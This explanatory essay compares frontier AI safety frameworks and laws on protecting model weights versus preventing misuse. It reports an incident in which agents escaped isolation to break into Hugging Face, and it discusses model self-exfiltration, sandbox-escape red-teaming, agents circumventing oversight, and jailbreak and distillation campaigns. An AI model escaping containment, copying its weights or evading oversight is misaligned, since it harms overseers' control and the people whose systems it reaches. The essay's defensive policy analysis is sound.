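OpenAI separates the two objectives most clearly. It rates a capability "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, such as by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with a High capability needs security controls during development and safeguards against misuse before anyone outside the company gets access. This timing makes sense because a thief can copy a model as soon as its weights exist, but customers can't misuse it until it is released.

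OpenAI requires only security controls for a model that reaches the High level in AI self-improvement. A model reaches this level when it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as if each of them had a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI explains that it wants large security investments well under way before a model can improve itself without people. The rule also fits the difference between the two objectives. Customers have many honest uses for a good engineering assistant, so there is no obvious class of requests to refuse, but a foreign state that stole the model could use it to speed up its own AI research.

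Under OpenAI's policy, high cybersecurity ability triggers three sets of measures: security controls, safeguards against malicious users before external release, and safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use. OpenAI describes each set in a separate appendix, with separate tests. For example, a red team might test the safeguards against malicious users by measuring how many fake accounts it can open without detection, and test the safeguards against a misaligned model by trying to escape from a deliberately weakened sandbox.

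Google DeepMind recommends a RAND level for protecting the weights at each threshold, with SL2 for models that would give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. Release depends on a separate safety case, a structured argument that the deployment is acceptably safe. A model that helps with weapons could therefore need very strong safeguards on use but only SL2 protection for its weights.

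Anthropic applies one test to both objectives. For chemical and biological weapons, it recommends that a developer make a strong argument that nobody will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe "via their usage of product surfaces or via theft of model weights". Product surfaces are the apps and APIs through which customers reach a model. The argument must hold for both routes, so a developer with excellent classifiers still can't make it if its data centre is badly guarded.

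The two halves of the argument can still differ in strength. For known weapons, Anthropic wants safeguards on use that are hard to bypass reliably, but mentions only precautions against "opportunistic theft" of the weights. For novel weapons, it wants both protections to withstand well-resourced attackers. Anthropic doesn't mention theft in its threshold for AI systems that might sabotage the organisations relying on them, because the danger comes from what the model does where it is already running.

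### What happened to Anthropic's separate standards?

Anthropic used to keep the two objectives further apart. From October 2024, a dangerous capability could require it to meet the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Security Standard, the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, or both. Anthropic's (2026) record of changes to the policy still includes its original plans for the two standards. The deployment plan had four layers: controls on who gets access, classifiers that run during the conversation, slower monitoring afterwards, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks. The security plan included temporary, approved access to weights, research tools that don't expose the weights, and decoy copies to catch intruders. Both plans included "access controls", but the term referred to rules for customers in the deployment plan and rules for staff who handle the weights file in the security plan.

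Having two standards let Anthropic change one without the other. In May 2025 it narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. Anthropic reasoned in its changelog that the biological threat it worried about required many people to have an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to cause this. It added that relatively few employees might be able to steal the model.

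The first half of this argument is reasonable, because a jailbreak that anyone can copy from a web forum spreads quickly. The second half is weaker, because a single employee could publish the weights for everyone to download. LLaMA spread after one leak, probably from an approved outside researcher. The developer also can't recall leaked weights, though it can repair its classifiers after a jailbreak.

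Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, replaced this structure. Under the previous version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

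Anthropic now promises to delay development only in limited circumstances. One is when it has, or will soon have, a model that meets its threshold for automating AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. Another is when all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments and Anthropic can't yet make equally strong ones. It says it may pause in other cases, but doesn't promise to.

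Version 3 also dropped the fixed lists of controls for future models, which Anthropic had found too rigid. The name "ASL-3" remains for protections Anthropic already has, and covers both classifiers and weight security. The new approach makes it easier for a developer to adapt, but outsiders no longer have a simple way to check whether a model meets the security standard and, separately, whether it meets the deployment standard. They now have to look in the Risk Reports that Anthropic publishes every three to six months, which must describe its security, deployment safeguards and alignment measures.

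### Did OpenAI revise its framework after the Hugging Face incident?

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI said it needed an approach that went beyond the existing framework and that it would "evolve" the document. It does not appear to have published a revision by mid-November 2026.

The delay matters because the April 2025 text contains little about models as capable as Astra. For any capability rated "Critical", the level above High, the text requires OpenAI to halt further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. The appendices give examples of these only for High. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity under the existing framework and described the model's safeguards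 in a separate post.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes more of the new practice. OpenAI now reviews a model before it moves from research to internal use, and again before it is released to customers. During research, when OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave, it relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, and it thinks frontier training should take place without live internet access. This deals with the kind of failure that led to the Hugging Face break-in. But until OpenAI adds these rules to its framework, outsiders have to piece its policy together from posts written for different purposes.

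### How far do the policies cover internal use?

At the High level, OpenAI's safeguards against malicious users apply before external release, so they don't clearly cover an employee who uses a model to cause harm. The rules for internal use deal with misaligned models. The security controls would limit which employees can access a model, but not what they ask it to do. For Critical models, the framework mentions malicious insiders, and OpenAI wants protection against internal and external attackers.

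Anthropic explicitly covers misuse by employees, but only in its recommendations for models that can automate AI research. For those models, it thinks a developer should be able to show that even insiders with the greatest access would get little help from them in causing a catastrophe. The developer would need an internal usage policy and controls to stop anyone, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around it. Anthropic is unusual in planning for misuse by the people who run the company.

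Anthropic's Risk Reports cover every publicly deployed model, but they cover an internal model only if it adds significantly to the risks from misalignment or automated research. Anthropic therefore need not include an unreleased model just because it could help someone make weapons. Staff may be unlikely to misuse such a model, but a thief could steal its weights as easily as a released model's.

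In September 2025, Google DeepMind revised its policy to extend safety-case reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach its AI-research thresholds. Like Anthropic's rule, the revised policy covers these models more fully than internal models that are dangerous for other reasons.

### How do the frameworks score?

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs itself. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the difficulty of the task alone doesn't explain most of the low scores.

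The criteria for reducing risk distinguish between containment measures, which prevent theft of a model or stop the model from copying itself to outside systems, and deployment measures, which prevent misuse. The median score for reducing risk was 21%. Under the study's criteria, a company should also specify how well its protections must work once a model becomes dangerous. For example, a developer might commit to a maximum success rate for jailbreaks and, separately, name the class of attacker that should be unable to steal the weights. A promise of "appropriate safeguards" includes neither commitment, so an outsider couldn't tell which objective the company had neglected.

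An overall score has the same problem. Containment and deployment measures share one of four headings, so a company with a good audit committee could score well while saying almost nothing about how it protects its weights. Anthropic's 34% is not a measure of its weight security, and it predates version 3 of the company's policy.

Stelling and colleagues graded companies' written commitments, not their practices. A developer with excellent security would score badly if it hadn't published the details, and strong promises might earn a high score despite poor security. Their comments on wording are probably more useful than the exact percentages. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. The group also found that some commitments had weakened over time and that companies didn't always explain why. Anthropic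 did explain its 2025 change on insiders, so outsiders can argue with it.

### What do the EU rules require?

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. The accompanying Code of Practice describes how a developer can comply. Developers can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must meet the duties in Article 55 either way.

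| Text | Duties about copying | Duties about harm through the model | Duties that cover both |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "An adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure | Adversarial testing (partly) | "Assess and mitigate possible systemic risks"; report serious incidents |
| EU Code of Practice | Commitment 6, on security mitigations | Commitment 5, on safety mitigations | Publish model reports to regulators; report serious incidents |
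| California's SB 53 | "Cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" | Manage the risks of internal use | Mitigate catastrophic risks; publish and follow a framework; report critical incidents |

The Act requires "cybersecurity protection" for a model, and recital 115, which explains the article, lists both "model theft" and "circumvention of safety measures". A jailbreak circumvents safety measures without exposing any weights, so a developer could read the duty as covering some failures of safe use as well as theft.

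The Code clears up much of this by giving each objective its own commitment. Under the safety commitment, a developer might filter training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor inputs and outputs, or release the model in stages. Under the security commitment, it must specify which attackers, including insiders, its protections are meant to stop, and guard against unauthorized access, unauthorized release and theft. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that the Act contains relatively little on malicious misuse of agents, while the Code requires extensive measures for both misuse prevention and cybersecurity.

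The two commitments also end at different times. The security commitment doesn't cover a model if anyone can already download a more capable one, and it ends once the developer publishes the model's weights. The safety commitment continues in both cases because a published model can still cause harm, although its developer then has fewer ways to prevent it.

The Code also treats the theft of weights as serious before anyone uses the stolen copy. It requires developers to make an initial report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the exfiltration of weights, including by the model itself.

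Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act's approach suits fixed products better than agents, whose risks depend on where people deploy them and what the agents can do there. This problem affects safe use much more than weight confidentiality. The weights are files on known servers, so an inspector can ask who may read them. An agent's safety changes each time a customer gives it a new tool or password, even if the weights stay the same.

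### What do California and New York require?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its main duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a framework that addresses both objectives. The framework must describe the developer's "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". It must separately explain how the developer reduces catastrophic risks and manages risks from internal use, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms".

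The word "unreleased" describes the weights, so it should cover a model that millions of people use through an app, as long as nobody outside the company has received its weights. A reader who thinks it describes the model might conclude that the duty ends when the product launches, even though the weights often move to many more servers at that point.

SB 53 is stricter about describing protections than about reporting thefts, where the EU Code is better. Under SB 53's heading for weight theft, a theft is a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a developer's best model were stolen but it knew of no injuries, it might not have to report the theft under that heading. The injury condition is a poor fit for weight confidentiality, which fails as soon as someone has an unauthorized copy, and the best time to warn others is before anybody gets hurt.

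The law makes a company liable for fines of up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. This could encourage vague promises, because it is much harder to show that a developer has broken a commitment to "industry-standard protection" than to show that it has exceeded a yearly limit on how much data may leave its servers.

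Regulators may also enforce separate documents rather than the companies' well-known policies. Anthropic says that it handles definitions and requirements from laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published for specific regulatory obligations, has different sections for "Safety mitigations" and "Security risk management", much as the EU Code does. Anyone checking whether a company has broken the law needs to read these documents as well as its better-known policy.

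New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 required cybersecurity protections to reduce the risk of "unauthorized access to, or misuse of" frontier models. This combined both objectives in one duty, and a developer could have cited strong passwords as meeting both. Before the act took effect, the state amended it to follow California's law much more closely, with a framework that covers weight security and catastrophic risk. The amended act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California for incidents that pose no imminent danger to life.

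### What does "security" mean in these texts?

The word "security" can refer to protecting a model from people or to preventing the model from harming people. In its August post, OpenAI defined security measures as those that "limit what AI systems can access or affect". By that definition, cutting an agent off from the internet and denying it a password are both security measures. They would help prevent another Hugging Face incident, but they don't necessarily stop an employee from copying the weights.

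OpenAI was also working on weight protection at the time. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists encryption of the weights among the company's new security controls, along with sandboxes and limits on tools. Saying only that OpenAI has "strengthened security" doesn't tell a reader how much of the work went into each objective. Some measures serve both. An isolated network, for example, makes it harder for an agent to get out and for a thief to send weights out. But encrypting stored weights does nothing to control a running agent.

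The security appendix of the *Preparedness Framework* is ambiguous for a different reason. It calls for threat models that cover "frontier AI model access or misuse" and refers to general standards such as ISO 27001 and SOC 2, which many ordinary software companies also use. It never mentions model weights, though most of its measures would help protect them, including encryption, strict limits on staff access and approval of important changes by several people. A customer couldn't learn from a certificate under one of these standards whether a capable state could steal the model.

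References to RAND's levels look more precise but are also easy to misread. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic writes that protection against well-resourced attackers would probably mean security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". For novel biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic itself promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, which in the May 2025 version did not cover sophisticated insiders. The policy therefore does not show that Anthropic has reached SL4 or promised to reach it.

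For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic recommends a strong argument that even groups backed by "top-tier states" won't gain significant help from using or stealing the model, and it again suggests SL4. But RAND designed SL5, not SL4, for the top-priority operations of the most capable states, and such a model would be an obvious top priority. Anthropic seems aware of this mismatch, since its own plan includes experimental projects to achieve "unprecedented levels of security against the world's best-resourced attackers".

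Google DeepMind explained in its February 2025 version that when it cites a RAND level, it means the principle behind the level, not the particular measures RAND lists. A model at "SL2" in Google's sense should resist the same class of attacker as one at RAND's SL2, but Google may use different measures. Two companies could therefore cite the same level and protect their weights quite differently.

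None of RAND's security levels covers safe use, so a company could truthfully advertise SL4 protection for a chatbot that helps any customer write ransomware.

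## How should effort be divided between the two?

A developer with a limited budget should start with measures that both protect the weights and help prevent harmful use. After that, it has to choose what else to fund, because a measure that helps one objective can hinder the other, and because critics argue that one or both aren't worth much effort.

### Measures that serve both objectives

RAND limited its report to the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, and listed "the misuse of legitimate APIs" among the important problems it left out. But for SL3, the security level meant to stop criminal syndicates and dishonest insiders, RAND recommends several measures that a team working on misuse would also want.

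| SL3 measure | What it adds to weight confidentiality | What it adds to safe use |
|---|---|---|
| Block jailbreaks and queries about dangerous content | Little directly, though the same filter looks for queries that try to break into the system | Stops some harmful answers |
| Detect distillation | Makes it harder to imitate the model without stealing the file | Keeps more of the model's abilities behind its safeguards |
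| Limit how much output one login can request | Slows model extraction and distillation | Slows misuse that needs volume, such as mass phishing |
| Allow no unmonitored interface to sufficiently capable models | Closes a route that extraction could use unseen | Stops people from going around the classifiers and monitors |

Limiting how fast each login can receive output can protect the weights much more than it prevents misuse. RAND estimates that even at 100 tokens per second, an attacker would probably need months to get all the weights out. That estimate looks cautious, because at four bytes per token the attacker would receive about 35 MB a day, and even the 31 GB fragment in Sella Nevo's extreme example would take two and a half years. At the same speed, a customer could receive a 1,000-token answer about a nerve agent in ten seconds.

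The limit is also weak against a distiller with many accounts. In Anthropic's complaint against three Chinese developers, 24,000 accounts produced 16 million exchanges. If those exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens, each account would have needed less than two hours at 100 tokens per second. RAND therefore wants the developer to add up unusual behaviour across all of a user's sessions, and across all users. The developer can also use these records to identify a customer who splits a harmful project into innocent-looking questions.

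SL3 is still not a standard for safe use. RAND asks developers to block queries about dangerous content but doesn't define that content or say what share of the queries they must catch, so a developer could comply with a classifier that misses half of them. The SL3 red team might not notice, because RAND wants it to concentrate on the weights and the login systems. SL3 also has no rules about who may become a customer or which tools an agent may have. RAND considers the measures specific to AI models less reliable than most of the others on its list.

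Shared measures can also fail for both objectives at once. If a single gateway runs the classifiers, limits the amount of output and keeps the logs, an attacker who takes it over gets past all three. A developer should therefore keep some protections that don't depend on the gateway, such as the model's trained refusals and a separate hardware limit on outgoing data.

### Where the two objectives conflict

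A popular model needs many servers, and each server that runs it needs the weights. RAND notes that customers expect these models to be online at all times, which limits how far a developer can isolate them. The usual compromise is to protect copies according to their use. Training and research copies can stay on isolated networks, while customers use copies that run under confidential computing in as few data centres as demand allows. A developer can also sell the public a weaker model and reserve its strongest one for a small group. This only helps if the two products have different weights, which Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 do not.

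Customers' privacy is harder to reconcile with monitoring because many customers have good reasons to hide their data. For example, *How far behind are open models* mentions that people who run private tests of AI models may choose hosts that keep no data, to protect their test questions. But monitoring for slow misuse and distillation campaigns depends on stored records, so keeping no data can weaken both objectives.

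Classifiers that act during a conversation don't need a stored record, so the developer can keep running them for everyone. For slower checks, the customer can hold the records and review them, as Anthropic planned for its enterprise customers. The developer could also store only flagged exchanges, or only counts of requests by subject. Counts might reveal thousands of accounts behaving alike, but they would help little in judging whether one customer's questions about toxins were harmful.

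Outside testers raise a similar problem. RAND warns that an attacker could start from an auditor's privileged access to internal networks, and at SL3 it bars third-party services from accessing the weights. But the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, says some safety research requires access to the weights.

The developer can give most testers what they need without giving them a copy of the weights. To measure what a model could do for a criminal, testers need to query a version with its safeguards off, which the developer can host itself. The developer should still log the queries, because without logs this would be the unmonitored interface that RAND warns against. Researchers who study the model's internal workings can use an isolated room or a server that limits its output. These arrangements slow their work and let the developer watch people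 who are supposed to be checking it independently, so the two sides should agree in advance on who may read the logs.

Running a model on a customer's own premises weakens the developer's control over both the weights and how the model is used. The customer has a copy of the weights, which an employee could leak, as happened at one of Mistral's early-access customers. The customer can also switch off any safeguards that came with the model. It may not install the developer's fixes either, a problem that Bengio and colleagues describe for open-weight models.

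Confidential computing offers a partial solution. The customer could hold an encrypted file that only approved software can decrypt, and that software could include the classifiers. But the customer would also have the machine and unlimited time to attack it physically, and RAND found the technology weakest against physical attacks. A developer can avoid much of this risk by reserving machines in its own data centre for the customer. If the customer insists on having the model on site, the sensible choice is a model whose leak the developer could accept.

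### Is it worth protecting the weights?

One argument for weight security is that a thief would get a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to build, without the safeguards around it. Rodriguez and Harris asked Nevo whether the theft would still matter once newer models had surpassed the stolen one. Nevo said it would matter less for economic competition between countries, though he thought it could still give the thief years of advantage. He said newer models would not reduce the risk of misuse, because a model that can help someone do something terrible remains able to do so.

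His answer about misuse is the stronger of the two. A thief can now download open-weight models that are only months behind the frontier, so "years of advantage" is probably an overestimate for most thieves in 2026.

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage makes a more limited case. He replies to people who think that developers can't stop sophisticated states, or that stopping them would slow research too much. He concedes that AI companies are only months ahead of their closest competitors, so a measure that halved the speed of research would be untenable. He also expects that protecting most algorithmic ideas would cost too much.

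Like RAND, he considers weights more realistic to protect because they are large and almost nobody needs to read them. He thinks developers can make stealing a model more expensive than building one. He cites the private keys behind secure websites as evidence that a secret can be both useful and safe, since billions of people rely on them and companies routinely protect them from theft. The comparison is somewhat generous, because companies can already buy sealed devices for keys, while RAND's equivalent for weights still had to be invented.

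To spread the cost, Brundage wants governments and philanthropists to pay for confidential computing research and for free, well-documented designs for secure APIs, so that companies don't each have to develop their own. This would help smaller developers most.

In *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*, the software engineer Alec Muffett says he thinks efforts to keep model weights secret will fail. He accepts RAND's recommendations as good policy for something like a staff database but calls them useless for frontier models. His main example is Unix, an operating system that AT&T owned. AT&T supplied the source code to universities that needed it for research, under severe legal restrictions, but people largely ignored the restrictions and copied and hoarded the code. By about 1995, Linux, which anyone could read and change, had become a credible replacement, and most commercial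 versions of Unix later died out. Muffett also briefly cites the failed attempts to control cryptography and the copying of music and films. He concludes that a company should compete by giving its work away and staying ahead.

The three examples support him to different degrees. Copied music is a poor comparison for a hosted model, because everyone who bought a CD received a copy of the music, while an API customer never receives the weights. The comparison fits on-premises sales much better. Cryptographic methods can be explained in a textbook, so they resemble the algorithmic ideas that Brundage wouldn't try very hard to protect.

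Unix is Muffett's best example, but it leaked partly because AT&T had to hand out the code, which a developer of a hosted model can avoid. Linux's programmers wrote a new system that did the same job, so its success didn't depend on the leaks, and perfect secrecy at AT&T wouldn't have stopped them. This is a good argument against relying on secrecy to keep a commercial lead, but a weaker one against relying on it to prevent harm, because by Muffett's own dates the restrictions lasted about 20 years. A developer worried about biological weapons would be very glad to have a 20-year delay, and even a few months might be useful.

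### How much does misuse through an API matter?

Some people also doubt that safe use deserves much effort. In an online debate about whether to work on making hosted models harder to misuse, one AI safety researcher argued that catastrophes are difficult to cause by any means. The researcher reasoned that attackers can use AI to find software flaws, but defenders can use it to fix them, and that persuasive chatbots may not change society much more because people have already adapted to printing, radio and television. That leaves biological weapons as the most serious concern. If the researcher is right, a developer has less reason to spend heavily on stopping every jailbreak.

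A critic replied that the argument leaves out theft, and the sceptic agreed that theft was a separate question. The exchange also suggests that the budgets for API safeguards and weight security should grow together, because better safeguards make a stolen copy more attractive to an attacker who could get one, and better weight security leaves that attacker with only the API.

Another reply concerned AI systems that act on their own. A person who misuses a chatbot has to ask the right questions, hide their purpose and solve whatever the model can't. An escaped agent could plan by itself, over months and tens of thousands of queries, and recruit people for the physical work. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which no person planned, supports part of this reply, though the damage fell far short of a catastrophe.

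The sceptic's argument therefore counts more against perfecting a chatbot's refusals than against limiting agents. It also treats a harm as important only if it is very severe. The spying campaign that used Claude in 2025 was not a catastrophe, but the organisations that lost their data would probably have wanted better safeguards.

The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues didn't clearly favour either objective. Their top priority was government policies that deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets. Of the other nine priorities in their top ten by importance, two protect weights directly and two deal with agents. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a system can't do certain things, such as send out data without authorization, ranked ninth and could help with both objectives. None of the ten concerns chatbot jailbreaks, but the experts were ranking priorities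 for AI security, so the list may understate the value of work on misuse.

### Do open-weight models make both objectives futile?

The value of both objectives depends partly on how soon people can download a model as capable as the one a developer is guarding. If they can do so soon, both objectives can seem pointless, because a thief wouldn't need the developer's weights and a criminal wouldn't need its API. Several groups estimated the lag in 2026 by comparing open-weight models with earlier closed ones.

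| Estimate | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, June | General ability, average since January | About 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Cyber ability | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |
| Barry, for Epoch AI | Cyber ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December | Earlier frontier scores | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 days for Amazon Ergo |

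The general figure comes from *The Epoch Brief* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. It combines many tests into one index and found an average gap of 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025. Individual scores are quite uncertain. In Epoch AI's data, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6, with an uncertainty range of 148.4 to 159.3, which includes the scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

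AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* is more relevant to dangerous abilities. On 70 short hacking tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model from almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind. It also thinks its methods slightly understate what open-weight models can do.

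Later estimates fall in a similar range. Barry bases the estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* on Epoch AI's separate index of cyber ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that the best open-weight model in early December lagged by only about three months.

Public tests may make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models* found that the gap was almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. If the same correction applied to Epoch AI's figure, the gap would grow from four months to nearly eight. But according to the same article, some outside hosts run open-weight models badly, which could exaggerate the gap on private tests.

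The lag also seems to matter most on the hardest tasks. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports tests by Vals, an AI evaluation company, on two simulated company networks. A restricted OpenAI model completed about 81% of the objectives, and a DeepSeek model that anyone can download completed 73%. In the harder scenario, where the models had to use one company's network to reach another's, the scores were 27 and 21 out of 31. Each attempt cost $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model and $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's, so an attacker could afford many more tries with DeepSeek's.

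Tests of Kimi K3, the most capable open-weight model on cyber tasks at its release, support the same conclusion. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) rates it significantly below the newest frontier models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds that it failed the hardest levels of an exploit-writing test, but that its safeguards didn't stop it from trying.

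#### What can a delay buy?

A delay gives defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers can use an equally capable model without safeguards. The capability it holds back can be considerable. In December 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra had taken control of a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took control in a median of 15.4 hours, for $168. The network had no security staff to respond, and a configuration error gave the models a head start, so the result doesn't show that they could break into any real company.

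OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, one of similar ability would appear between January and April 2027. These dates are rough, because AISI cautions that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps closed models made from April 2026.

There is some evidence that defenders use the time. In April 2026, Anthropic gave 13 large US firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview. A social-media post reproduced by Mediafax summarises a paper comparing these firms with 267 Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic had excluded. The 13 firms each disclosed about 36 more flaws per month, on a base of 29. Over a four-month lag, that would be almost 1,900 more flaws in total. Compared with 26 large firms outside China, however, the gain was only about 40%, or some 600 flaws over the same period. Anthropic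 also chose the 13 firms, and the flaws they disclosed may not all have been fixed.

Fixing flaws may be the bottleneck. RAND recommends that a developer at SL3 install critical updates on production systems within seven days, and four months is plenty for a company that does this. But RAND reported in 2024 that 11% of Java codebases were still vulnerable to Log4Shell, more than two years after the flaw became public. In October 2026, so many critical flaws were revealed that people began to call the month "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, mentions reports that cyber responders were strained, though he thought it looked like the system was working.

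A delay can't protect systems that nobody repairs. It may also be less useful in biology, because nobody can install an update against a new pathogen. AISI's figures don't cover how far open-weight models lag in that field. A delay also doesn't restrain someone who steals the newest model, because the thief doesn't have to wait.

Still, the delay starts again with every new frontier model. A developer that guards each one always keeps the most dangerous abilities out of general use, though each ability stays restricted for only several months. Safeguards on the API can be worthwhile even after an open-weight model catches up, because some criminals will use whatever is most convenient. But by then the developer should have moved its weight-security effort to its next model.

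### Four questions for dividing the effort

A developer can't settle the division once for the whole company, because different deployments face different threats. For each one, it can list the serious harms it fears and ask four questions about each:

1. Who would cause the harm?
2. Would they need a copy of the weights, or only access to the model?
3. Could the developer reverse the failure?
4. Which measure would change the outcome?

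The first two questions identify the objective at risk. If access to the model is enough to cause the harm, more encryption of the weights won't help. The third affects how much the developer should spend on prevention. When the developer can't reverse a failure, detecting it afterwards is a poor substitute for stopping it. The fourth helps the developer avoid spending money on a measure just because it is easy to buy or advertise. The developer can test its answer to the fourth by describing the harm step by step and marking where the measure would have interrupted it.

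| Question | Model sold to vetted cyber defenders | Model used only inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Who would cause the harm? | A dishonest customer, someone with a customer's stolen login, an agent that attacks the wrong target, or spies | An employee, the company's own agents, or spies |
| Copy or access? | Access is enough, though spies may want a copy so that nobody can watch them | Employees and agents have access; outsiders need a copy or an employee's login |
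| Could the developer reverse it? | It can close an account, but can't undo a break-in or recall a copy | It can stop an agent, but can't undo the damage or recall a copy |
| Which measure would change the outcome? | Proof of permission for each target, with network limits that enforce it | Isolation, narrow permissions for agents, and alarms that stop the work |

In November 2026, OpenAI offered GPT-6 Cyber, a model for vetted defenders, to selected security customers. These customers need help with exploits, so the developer can't rely on refusing such requests. Vetting customers also doesn't establish whether each job is authorized. The developer could ask the owner of each target to confirm permission, then allow the agent to connect only to those targets. A customer that runs exploits on its own machines would escape this control, so the developer would also need logs and a contract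 that lets it investigate.

A small customer base makes the weights easier to protect. If 100 testers each received 200,000 tokens a day, about 29 GB would leave the servers in a year. RAND's example limit for SL4 would allow 50 GB for a 1 TB model, so the developer could cap output at a level that would shut down a mass-market chatbot. The developer would lose this advantage if it also served the same weights to the public. If the testers have a separate model, most of the additional effort should go into controlling what customers and their agents attack.

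For a model used only inside the company, customer vetting and public classifiers are largely irrelevant. Outsiders can't open an account, so theft becomes a more important route for them, and the developer needs strong weight security as soon as training produces a dangerous model. Because the developer has no public traffic to serve, it can isolate the model much more fully. Isolation also keeps the company's agents away from other people's systems, so it serves both objectives and is the best use of additional spending. It has to cover ordinary conveniences too, since OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a service for installing software.

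The fourth question also applies to the Hugging Face incident. Another detector might not have prevented it, because staff had already received an alarm and let the test continue. OpenAI's later rule on pausing work after severe alerts would have been more likely to change the outcome.

When several measures would help, the developer should start with those that take longest to build. Anthropic retrained a classifier and restored Fable 5 in less than three weeks, whereas RAND expects some of the changes for its highest security levels to take years. A company that waits until it has a dangerous model before redesigning its data centres will have to either delay the model or run it without being able to protect its weights.
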